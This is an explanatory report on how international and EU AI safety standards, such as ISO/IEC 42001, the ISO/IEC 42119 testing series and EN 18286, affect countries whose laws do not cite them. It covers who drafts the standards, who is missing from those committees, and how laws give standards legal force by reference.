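# Do AI safety standards reach countries whose laws never cite them?

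## What AI safety standards are and what it means for one to reach a country

AI safety standards are documents that describe how an organisation should build, test, document or manage artificial intelligence so that it does less harm. The best-known formal ones come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members represent countries. A joint committee of the two bodies drafts them. ISO says the committee was created in 2017 and lists its secretariat at the American National Standards Institute in Washington.

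People use AI models in many countries whose laws and regulations name no AI safety standard ("non-citing countries"). A standard can still affect such a country, for instance when a customer there writes it into a contract or a foreign company follows it for everything it sells. How large the effect is depends on which document is meant and what counts as an effect.

### Standards, regulations and conformity assessment

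The British household plug shows the difference between three things that people often call "standards". The first is a technical standard, BS 1363, which specifies the size and spacing of the pins, among other things. It does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it. The second is a technical regulation, a mandatory government rule on products or production methods. Regulations from 1994 require most household appliances sold in the United Kingdom to carry a plug that conforms to BS 1363. The third is conformity assessment, which is checking whether a product conforms, by testing, inspection, audit or certification. For plugs, a laboratory measures and heats samples, and an approved body issues a certificate.

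*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi's study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, uses the ISO and IEC definition of a technical standard. Under this definition, a standard sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, its drafters have reached consensus on it, and a recognised body has approved it. It is voluntary unless something else, such as a law or a contract, makes it binding. Some scholars prefer a wider definition that also covers rules from business consortia and open-source communities. The narrow one is more useful here because a recognised body's approval lets legislators, trade negotiators and certifiers treat a text as a standard.

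### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the international AI standards that are beginning to find users, which they described as the exception. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs itself, not how any particular product performs. It was published on 18 December 2023 and is 51 pages long (IEC, 2023). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text without technical changes.

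Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard. It first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organisation then sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, assesses how its AI systems could affect the organisation, individuals and societies, and chooses measures, called controls, to address the risks it finds. It must also carry out an impact assessment, which covers the consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. As with other management standards, the organisation then keeps records, conducts internal audits at planned intervals, holds management reviews and corrects whatever went wrong. An outside certifier can audit the management system and issue a certificate.

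An annex lists 38 controls, including a channel for reporting concerns, a record of where data came from, a plan for telling users about incidents, and event logs that run at least while the system is in use. An organisation must compare its own selection of controls with the list and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can leave a control out if, for example, its own risk assessment did not find it necessary.

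The control on testing matters most for AI safety. In ISO texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under this control the organisation "shall define and document verification and validation measures" and specify criteria for their use. It chooses the testing methods, the test data, the acceptable error rates and the conditions for release. The recommendation to then evaluate the system against those criteria appears in a separate annex of guidance, which the organisation may modify. If a system falls short, the organisation should reconsider or manage the deficiencies, but the annex does not forbid releasing the system.

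An auditor can certify a company's management process without testing its model. Two companies selling chatbots for the same purpose could both hold valid certificates even if one had decided to accept one dangerous answer in every hundred trials and the other one in every hundred thousand. A reader could not learn either chatbot's error rate from the certificates. The auditor would check that each company had set its criteria through an orderly process, had the designated managers accept the remaining risk, and kept the records. These practices are useful, since a company without them is less likely to notice trouble.

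Certifying the organisation may still make sense, because its certificate stays useful for longer than one for a single model. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that developers change large language models (the systems behind chatbots) so often that a model's certificate might lose its value soon after issue. The supporting documents for certifying organisations are also further along. By mid-2026, according to ISO's list of the committee's work, the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems had been published, while guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems themselves was still a draft.

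### Vocabulary, risk guidance and testing

ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms and describes the roles of those who develop, supply, use or are affected by an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition as a normative reference, which makes some or all of that edition's content part of 42001's requirements, so anyone who applies 42001 also adopts the definitions. The 2022 edition predates the spread of chatbots. An amendment with terms for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) was still a draft in DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the version that the German standards body released for comment.

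ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk but sets no threshold that a model could fail. The notes in 42001 refer readers to it for help with deciding how much risk to accept and with analysing effects on individuals and societies. China is drafting a counterpart for generative AI with other countries, according to Xinhua's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a November report from the Chinese state news agency. The text covers risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, and Xinhua calls it the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. It appears to be the draft technical specification that ISO lists on addressing risks in generative AI systems.

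Testing standards come closest to what most people would expect a safety standard to be, and they are the least finished. The series is ISO/IEC 42119:

- Part 2, an overview, is the only part in ISO's list that has been published. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply an older series on software testing to AI systems, using the risks of a system to decide which tests suit it. Its stated scope mentions no score that a system has to reach.
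- Part 3 deals with verification and validation, including formal methods (mathematical proof that a system has some property), simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* reached the stage of formal approval in February 2026, and ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the entry under which an American standards shop sells the text, still had it as a final draft in August.
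- Part 7 is about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The committee registered ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* as a project in April 2025, and it had not moved past that stage by mid-2026.
- Part 8 would cover systems that take a written prompt and return text, which includes most chatbots. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* counts safety as part of quality and draws on red teaming; a working group has prepared a draft. Singapore proposed it, with a focus on benchmarking as well, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*.

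All four are technical specifications, which ISO can also use when experts do not yet agree enough for a full standard. So the part most relevant to today's chatbots is among the furthest from publication.

Even a complete series of standards might leave much unspecified. Roberts and Ziosi contrast AI with the shipping container, which can be built and tested from a standard that gives its dimensions and performance requirements. They expect advanced AI to need a further layer of detailed specifications beneath the standards, because ISO takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard and testing methods change faster than that. At a 2026 conference covered in White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, OECD economist Luis Aranda said that standards "tell you what good looks like" but not "how to measure good".

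### Documents that work like standards

Much of that detail comes from documents that no recognised standards body has approved. Companies and officials often treat them as standards anyway.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is probably the most familiar. It is voluntary, although a government agency publishes it, and it divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. White reports that American organisations rely on it and on NIST's other AI documents because the United States has a patchwork of state laws and no general federal one. The framework is not fully separate from formal standards, since a note in 42001 refers readers to it for a description of the roles people play in the life of an AI system.

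The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Companies that sign it commit to documenting their models and adopting a copyright policy. For the most capable models, they also commit to model evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work) and to reporting serious incidents. Signing is optional, but the code's link to EU law gives it more weight than most voluntary texts.

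The developers of the most advanced models also write their own safety frameworks. In these, a company typically names the dangerous capabilities it will look for, such as help with making biological weapons, and the safeguards it will add if it finds those capabilities. These frameworks can be much more specific about a model than ISO/IEC 42001 is. Their weakness is that the same company writes the framework, judges whether it has followed it and can rewrite it.

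Government institutes have begun to supply common methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of these institutes, from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. Roberts and Ziosi found that such groups tend to work faster and more closely with developers than traditional standards bodies do. Their interviewees also felt overwhelmed by the number of documents. With so many available, a company or government can pick whichever suits it best.

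### Three questions about reach

"Reaching" a country could mean several things, and one of these documents may often reach a country in one sense but not another, so it is better to ask three separate questions.

**Does a duty exist that someone in the country can enforce?** The enforcer might be a regulator, a court, or a customer with a contract. ISO/IEC 42001 does not create such a duty by itself. Its requirements apply only to organisations that have chosen to conform, and the usual penalty for failing to meet them is losing the certificate.

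**Does the company do what the standard asks for the product used in that country?** A company may test one version of a model and sell another, or test it in English for people who will write to it in Swahili. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the impact assessment to take account of the technical and societal context of deployment and of the "applicable jurisdictions", but the company decides how thoroughly to look at each country.

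**Can anyone in the country see the evidence?** Most of the evidence under ISO/IEC 42001 is internal. The company may share the results of an impact assessment with interested parties, but it decides who those parties are. One control requires technical documentation for each relevant category of interested party and lists supervisory authorities as an example, but the company also decides what each category needs.

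The answers can differ, as an invented case shows. A company with a 42001 certificate licenses a medical chatbot to a chain of clinics in a non-citing country. Before every release, it tests whether the chatbot recommends dangerous doses. The clinics get the same release as other customers and use it in the language it was tested in. Nobody in the country can compel the company to run those tests, so there is no duty, but the conduct still occurs and patients there benefit from it. The clinics have only some of the evidence. They can look up the certificate, but the company keeps the test results internally, so a doctor can't find out how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong.

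The next year, the clinics negotiate a new contract that requires the company to test every release and send them the results. The company now has a duty to test, although no law has changed. To save money, it then moves the clinics to a cheaper version that it has never tested and sends them the old results. The clinics have an enforceable right to testing and a report, but the report covers a version their patients no longer use.

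## Who writes the standards and who is missing

Countries take part in ISO and IEC through their national standards bodies. Some of these are private, like the American National Standards Institute, and others belong to the state, like China's. On each committee, a body can be a participating member, which votes and must take part, or an observing member, which receives the documents and may comment on them. The AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, sits under JTC 1, a larger committee for information technology.

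### From proposal to publication

In October 2024 the AI committee met in Versailles and discussed a proposal for guidance on the quality of the data that generative AI produces. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the proposers had already completed the official form, attached a draft outline and nominated an editor from India. Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and four other countries abstained, but the committee decided to hold a ballot on the proposal.

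A standard that starts this way goes through five steps:

1. Participating members have twelve weeks to vote on whether to begin the project. Several of them must also offer experts to work on it.
2. A working group writes the text. National bodies nominate its experts, who take part as individuals. A convenor runs the meetings and judges when the group agrees, while the project editor looks after the text and proposes an answer to each comment.
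3. The committee's members receive the draft and send written comments. The working group accepts, adapts or rejects each one.
4. All members of ISO and IEC can vote in an enquiry ballot, including countries outside the committee. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and less than a quarter of all votes are negative.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard after final corrections and sometimes one more vote.

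These rules come from Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives. ISO and IEC each used to add their own supplement, but a single edition was due to take effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026).

Most of the time spent developing a standard passes before countries outside the committee can vote on it. The committee allowed 36 months for a standard on "AI-enhanced nudging", the use of AI to steer people's choices. It scheduled publication for April 2027 and the enquiry ballot, when those countries could first vote, for June 2026, about 26 months into the process.

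It is hard to change much in a draft once it reaches the enquiry ballot. Suppose a draft tells developers to test a chatbot "in its intended language", and an expert from Tanzania would prefer "in every language in which it is offered". If she sits in the working group, she can suggest the wording in the first month and argue for it at each meeting. If she first sees the text at the enquiry ballot, her national body can still send the comment, but the working group will discuss it without her. Her country can then vote no, but if 40 countries vote, it would need nine others to vote no to block the draft.

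Countries outside the AI committee have even less say over the testing documents in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. These documents are technical specifications, which skip the enquiry ballot, so a country can vote on them only if it is a participating member of the committee.

### Members, attendance and posts in the AI committee

In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members for the AI committee. Attendance since then suggests that the committee has grown. Its April 2026 plenary in Singapore, the first in Southeast Asia, drew more than 250 experts and representatives from over 35 countries, according to InDiplomacy (2026). Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reports over 350 experts from 70 countries at the New Delhi plenary a year earlier. Seventy is well above the 47 members listed in 2020 and about twice the Singapore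 figure, so it may include more than the national delegations.

The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, names the countries that attend its plenaries, which makes it possible to look at attendance by region and income. *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) reports 47 participating members, 58 observing members and more than 4,500 experts, but far fewer countries attend the plenaries. The table draws on the lists that ISO/IEC JTC 1 published for Singapore (2025), Chengdu (2025) and São Paulo (2026). Its last two columns count participating and observing members together.

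| JTC 1 plenary | Participating members | Observing members | From Africa | From Latin America and the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, May 2025 | 29 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Chengdu, November 2025 | 27 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| São Paulo, May 2026 | 25 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 25 participating members in São Paulo, 13 were European, counting Russia. Twenty were high-income countries by the World Bank's classification, and none was low-income. These counts do not show the size of each delegation. The Chinese delegation had 29 of the more than 100 delegates in Chengdu, according to *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* by SESEC, the project that represents European standards bodies in China.

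The posts that shape a text are even more concentrated. The United States holds the AI committee's secretariat, and the committee's chair, Wael Diab, serves until the end of 2027. At Versailles the committee thanked twelve convenors of working, joint and advisory groups, eleven from high-income countries and one from China. For 2025 to 2027 it appointed convenors from Ireland to two of its five main working groups and one from Japan to a third. Chinese officials said in November 2026 that Chinese experts held two convenorships, or 40%, which is consistent with their leading the remaining two groups.

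At Versailles, the committee also re-appointed project editors to 27 posts. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each and South Korea three. Canada, China, India and the United States had two each, and Australia, Austria, France and Sweden one each. Nobody from Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia or the Middle East held one of these posts. A few people from these regions held smaller roles, including a Filipino member of the group that drafted the resolutions.

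Six new proposals at the same meeting went forward to a ballot, and the editors nominated for them were, by contrast, all from Asia: three from India and one each from China, Japan and South Korea. The United States and the United Kingdom each objected to four of the proposals but could not stop the ballots. So rich Western countries do not control what the committee takes up, even though they hold most of the editing posts. Brazil, the only Latin American country named in the record of votes, abstained on all six.

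Other organisations can take part as liaisons, which see documents and comment but do not vote. In 2020 ISO listed eight liaisons with broad access to the committee. By mid-2026 it listed 26, plus three that work only with particular groups. These 29 include Consumers International, UNESCO and the European Trade Union Confederation. About ten are European bodies. The list does not include the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or Latin America's regional organisations.

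### Leadership across ISO and IEC

The AI committee is young and small, so its figures could be a fluke. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, provides a longer record. It uses more than two decades of annual reports, archived web pages and institutional data to count the committees each country had joined as a participating member and the leadership posts each held. These posts were secretariats and convenorships for ISO, and only secretariats for IEC.

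China's rise is the largest change. China held 21 leadership posts in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-largest share. It took part in 465 ISO committees in 2005 and 763 in 2024, more than any major Western power. At IEC it held 15 secretariats in 2024, behind Germany with 38 and the United States with 27.

Most of the world gained little from this shift. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84% of ISO leadership posts in 2023. Countries outside China and the OECD held 4.5%, up from 1% in 1998, but their share has barely changed in the past decade. At IEC, their share fell from 2% to 1%. India ranked third in the world for science and engineering articles but only 15th for ISO leadership, with 24 posts, and had none at IEC. By that measure, its three proposals at Versailles are a stronger showing than usual.

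The dataset covers every subject from screws to software and does not separate out AI. It counts seats, but a country that sends one well-prepared expert may achieve more than a country that sends five. It sorts people by country, although companies pay for much of the work. The researchers point out that an American company with offices in London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney could support experts in several national delegations at once. Votes and proposals by country would show influence more directly, but most are not public.

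The United States Studies Centre also compared countries' leadership posts with their output of patents and scientific articles. European countries hold more posts than their output would predict, and China holds fewer. A survey of American industry ordered by the US Congress found in 2022 that the growth in Chinese participation had brought little increase in effective influence. Both findings weaken the claim that China has captured ISO and IEC. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, however, Chinese companies made 4% of the contributions to standards in 2002 and 55% in 2021, and participants complained of many low-quality proposals.

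### China's 78 standards and their use abroad

On 24 November 2026 a Chinese official, Sun Wei, told a press conference that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 on general subjects, such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total appears to include unfinished work, because officials' examples included a smart-city project that had only just been approved to start, as well as published standards on managing water systems.

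The Chinese government plans to translate 78 national standards into twelve languages, a figure that is easy to confuse with the other 78 in the Chinese coverage. The first 15 translations are out, including versions in English, Khmer and Lao.

A week later the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran an article on whether anyone abroad was using the Chinese-led standards (人民日报海外版, *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？*, 2026). Its clearest case is a standard on managing data quality, which 付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, identifies as ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the Chinese institute that organises much of this work, said that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. Neither article names the bodies or the document in which they adopted it. If he is right, a standard whose development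 Chinese experts led could affect what companies must show in Europe.

The rest of the article mostly describes preparatory work. China has started joint standardisation projects with Cambodia and Laos and set up a working group aimed at Southeast Asia. It is also working with Russia to study methods for testing large models. An expert at Fan's institute described how Chinese model developers could apply the draft guidance on generative AI risks, but that would be domestic use. Sun said that Chinese companies still have trouble getting their products certified abroad. The article gives no figures for how many foreign companies, regulators or certificates rely on a Chinese-led AI standard.

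China's investment in people is visible in the AI committee, where 人民日报海外版 reports 155 Chinese expert registrations, covering every working group. Someone in two groups is counted twice, but few countries could come close to that number.

### The European committee

Europe has a separate committee for AI standards, JTC 21. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and drafts standards that the European Commission has requested to support the EU's AI Act. Its voting members are the standards bodies of EU countries and some neighbours, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Türkiye. Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya have no vote.

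Countries outside Europe can still influence European standards indirectly. ISO, IEC and the European organisations can develop texts in parallel, so an argument a country wins in the ISO/IEC AI committee can carry over into a European standard. A multinational company can take part through the national body of a European country where it has an office. Governments can also talk to the European committee, and 人民日报海外版 mentions a dialogue between China and European AI standardisers on testing and methods.

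For a country outside Europe with few AI companies, this is a poor substitute for a seat. It could spend years in the AI committee, where its vote counts as much as Germany's, and then find that the standard with legal weight in its export market came from JTC 21. The United States Studies Centre described this tension in 2024, noting how complicated it was for the EU to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 while putting its own AI Act into effect.

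### Why countries are absent

Expert time is probably the largest cost. The 27 editing posts at Versailles covered 27 different documents, and commenting usefully on any of them requires someone who understands both the technology and the text. In rich countries that person often works for a technology company, which pays for their time and travel because the standard may affect its products. Some governments also pay. The United States Studies Centre cites accounts of Chinese tax credits and subsidies that depend on how many experts or proposals a company sends. A country with few AI developers and a small standards budget has neither source of money.

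A country missing from standards committees may have few people to send. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that universities in much of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania often lack computing equipment and specialised teachers, that AI courses are mostly in English, and that companies abroad hire many of the best graduates. They cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves to another country. These findings concern AI research in general, so they only indirectly explain why countries are missing from the committees, but they suggest that paying for travel will not be enough.

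Travel still affects who attends. The AI committee usually holds two week-long plenaries a year. ISO scheduled one in Montréal for October 2026 and provisionally lists Brazil for April 2027 and Portugal for October 2027. But distance does not fully explain attendance. When JTC 1 met in São Paulo, Brazil and Peru were the only Latin American countries listed. Ecuador, which had attended in both Singapore and Chengdu, was not.

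Language is another barrier. The official languages of ISO and IEC are English, French and Russian, and experts do most of the drafting in English. Membership fees are probably a smaller obstacle, because countries with smaller economies pay less.

Small countries can take part in writing the standards. Ireland, with a little over five million people, has two convenors in the AI committee. Luxembourg attended all three JTC 1 plenaries in the table and supplied two of the five people the AI committee chose to represent it at MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks. Both countries are rich and host large technology companies.

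### Does absence change the standards?

One of the two complaints about countries' absence from standards bodies is that it is unfair, because people should have a say in rules that affect them. The usual answer is that standards are voluntary and any country may join, but this answer is weaker when a foreign law, a large customer or a trade rule makes a standard hard to avoid. Trade law recognises the problem to some extent, since whether a standard counts as "international" depends partly on whether the body that wrote it was open to all countries.

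The other complaint is that the standards themselves turn out worse, or at least different. The best evidence is which standards exist. The draft specification for testing chatbots is on the committee's programme because Singapore proposed it. India's three proposals at Versailles covered removing personal data from training sets, assessing reliability, and the quality of generated data. When India hosted the plenary in 2025, its officials asked for standards on voice and image data because the country has so many languages. A government with nobody on the committee cannot start a project this way.

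It is much harder to find a particular requirement that would have been different, because the committee does not publish who won or lost each argument over wording. Outsiders have to guess from what absent countries say elsewhere. Okolo and Raji describe the African Union's AI strategy, which puts risks into four groups: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. It covers electronic waste, data centres that threaten water supplies, unemployment and the loss of indigenous knowledge. An African editor might have pushed to include some of these in an international list of AI risks.

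Wider participation might have changed little in practice for ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard leaves so much to the company. A company can already consider water use or indigenous knowledge if it wants to, and would probably find a way around a longer list of topics if it didn't. Absence should matter more for testing standards, where someone has to choose which languages to test, which harms to look for and how to score the answers. If nobody in the working group speaks Swahili, the examples and methods are unlikely to suit it. The document on testing chatbots is still a draft, so countries that join now could influence it.

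Taking part in writing a standard may make a country more likely to adopt it later, but it is not necessary. According to JTC 1's business plan, nearly 140 states issue electronic passports that use its standards for biometric data. JTC 1 has 105 members, including observers, so on these figures more than 30 of those states do not belong to it. However, states have reasons to adopt passport standards that do not apply to an AI management standard. A passport is of little use if foreign border systems cannot read it, and the UN's aviation agency, which asked for the revised standards, will make them mandatory from 2030.

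Participating in the AI committee might make a country more likely to adopt its standards. India, for example, is active in the committee and has adopted ISO/IEC 42001. But one country is weak evidence, and the things that let a country participate, such as money, exports and a technology industry, also make adoption useful. A fair test would take countries with similar incomes and trade, and compare what those that joined the committee later adopted with what the others did. Until someone runs this test, the claim is plausible but unproven.

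### What the standards bodies offer in reply

Defenders of ISO and IEC point to their voting rules, which do protect countries that take part. Each participating member has one vote, so Nigeria counts as much as the United States, and the Versailles ballots went ahead over American and British objections. A draft also needs broad agreement, which protects small countries from a text that a few large ones favour. But these protections come late in the process and work mainly by blocking texts, and they do not help a country supply an editor or write the first draft.

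Support for developing countries deals with the earlier steps. One of JTC 1's stated aims is to increase these countries' participation, and ISO allows an experienced member to share a post with a less experienced one, which it calls twinning. Other governments also help. Australia has paid for a two-year project on standards for emerging technologies in Southeast Asia, where China now runs its own joint projects. The recipients gain skills and contacts, though each donor probably also hopes they will come to prefer its approach.

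Many of JTC 1's working groups meet online, which removes the cost of travel. Taking part still requires time, and some members would have to attend at night, since a meeting at 2 p.m. in Geneva in summer starts at midnight in Fiji. Attendance at JTC 1 plenaries does not yet show that these efforts are working. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the number of observing members present fell from six to one and the number of African countries from six to two, though three meetings in different places are too few to establish a decline.

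ISO, IEC and the ITU held a summit on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025. In a joint statement, they committed to making their community of contributors more inclusive, providing training through partnerships between governments and companies, and giving more attention to human rights and the social effects of AI. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, much of the discussion was about how countries could build their own capacity to govern AI in telecommunications, finance and energy.

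Okolo and Raji argue that excluded countries should help start international agreements, instead of joining on the sidelines or signing a text others have finished. In the AI committee, this would mean going beyond attendance to more proposals, editors and convenors from Africa and Latin America, all of which the committee already records in its published resolutions. If the plenary planned for Brazil in April 2027 goes ahead, its resolutions will show whether any Latin American country has put forward a project or an editor.

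## How a law takes in a standard by reference

A country that had no part in writing a standard can still give it legal force by naming it in a law, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. This saves a legislature from copying out the 51 pages of ISO/IEC 42001 or working out how to test a chatbot. Companies from countries whose laws cite no AI safety standards still encounter the practice when they sell abroad, and those countries may want to use it themselves one day. Courts can also give weight to a standard that no law mentions.

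### One clause, two versions

Suppose a parliament wants companies to test medical chatbots before the public can use them. It writes a clause that ties a duty to a document, and it has to decide which edition of the document it means. A dated reference would look like this:

> Before offering a medical chatbot to the public, its provider shall test it in accordance with Standard 500:2027.

An undated reference would look like this:

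> Before offering a medical chatbot to the public, its provider shall test it in accordance with Standard 500, as revised from time to time.

On the day the law takes effect, the two clauses mean the same thing. The 2027 edition of this invented standard requires 200 test questions, all in one language. In 2030 the committee publishes a revision that requires 1,000 questions, spread across all the languages the provider offers the chatbot in.

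Under the dated clause, the duty stays at 200 questions until parliament amends the law. Providers know what the law requires, but the country keeps a method that the committee has abandoned, and the standards body may stop selling the 2027 edition. If the revision also dropped a test, a provider that has moved to the new edition elsewhere must keep running it for this country.

Under the undated clause, the duty grows fivefold on the day the revision comes out, although parliament has not discussed it. A provider that hears about the revision a month late has been breaking the law for a month. If the committee had instead cut the number to 50, the law would have become weaker without anyone in the country deciding to weaken it.

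Drafters can soften the effects of both dated and undated references, for example with a grace period or a power for a minister to adopt each new edition by notice. They also need to say which kind of reference they mean, because a clause that gives only the standard's number leaves a court to guess. Even a dated reference can bring later changes into the law if the standard it names cites other standards without dates.

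### What following the standard is worth

The legal effect depends on the rest of the clause. The words "shall test it in accordance with" make compliance mandatory, so a provider that instead ran a better test of its own design would still break the law.

Parliament could instead require medical chatbots to be reasonably safe, and add that the regulator shall presume this of any chatbot that passed the tests in Standard 500:2027. Under this presumption of conformity, a provider that followed the standard only has to show that it did so, and a regulator who still thinks the chatbot is dangerous has to show that it is. A provider may use its own method, but then has to prove that its chatbot is reasonably safe. Most providers will probably follow the standard, since that is cheaper to defend.

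The weakest kind of reference applies only after something has gone wrong. The law might give a provider that followed the standard a defence, which can end a claim once the provider proves it. Or it might let the court treat compliance as evidence that the provider took care, which is weaker because the court weighs it with everything else.

A reference also has only the legal force of the text that contains it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

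### Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC creates the presumption only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, has the reference published.

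By late 2026 one AI standard, EN 18286:2026, had come through this process. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard mainly covers how a company runs itself, so it sets no limit on how often a given hiring tool may wrongly reject an applicant.

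The legal benefit to a company of following EN 18286 is also less clear than the announcement suggests. The standard is aimed at Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but the European Commission's request to the standards bodies ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which cover subjects including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17, but only in a passage about standards still to be requested. The Commission evidently thinks the standard is worth citing, but a court may read Article 40 more narrowly.

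The standards for the other articles are further behind. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), only went out for its enquiry ballot in May 2026. The programme also includes work on cybersecurity and logging.

The standards are late. A timetable from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission first requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then replaced that request with a new one with a deadline of August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin that same month, so companies would have had to comply with the Act's general requirements before anyone had agreed on what they meant in practice.

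The EU postponed the deadline days before it arrived. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and gives the lack of standards as one reason for the delay. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

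Whether some manufacturers need an outside assessor will depend on the standards. Certain product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. EN 18286 alone falls far short of that. If standards or specifications covering the rest are not ready by August 2028, these manufacturers will have to pay for an outside assessor.

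CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of AI standards. An AI standard that passes its enquiry can skip the final vote, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it starts work on immediately after the standard is published.

The Official Journal's reference to EN 18286 is dated, meaning it covers only the 2026 edition. When the committee publishes an improved edition, that edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it too. In the meantime, a company that follows the newer and probably better text could have less legal protection than a competitor that follows the old one.

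The Commission also wants to change the wider system, and in October 2026 it proposed clearer deadlines, more use of specifications from outside the official European bodies, and interim documents to support conformity. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the aim is to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Even four years is a long time in AI, so the interim documents may be the most useful part for AI developers. But a faster procedure gives outsiders, who already struggle to follow the work, less time to notice a draft and object to it. In November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on how openly the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

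### Why the Code of Practice gives no presumption

No harmonised standard yet covers the duties that Article 55 of the Act places on companies that build the most capable models. These companies, which the Act calls providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A provider can show compliance by relying on the Code of Practice, following a harmonised standard once one exists, or convincing the Commission that another method is adequate. Of these, only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

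The code does not grant a presumption of conformity because it was drafted outside CEN and CENELEC and was never cited in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard. A group of independent experts wrote it with companies, academics and civil society. The Digital Omnibus says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU, which could have strengthened the code. The Commission now assesses whether the code covers the Act's duties and publishes the result.

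For a company that has signed the code, the lack of a presumption of conformity may matter little in everyday dealings. The Commission enforces these duties itself, and it would look odd if it called the code adequate and then fined a company for following it. The lack of a presumption would matter more in a dispute. Suppose a company ran the evaluations the code describes but missed a dangerous capability. With a presumption, the Commission would first have to show why following the code was not enough. Without one, the company can cite the code in its defense but still has to persuade the Commission that it met Article 55.

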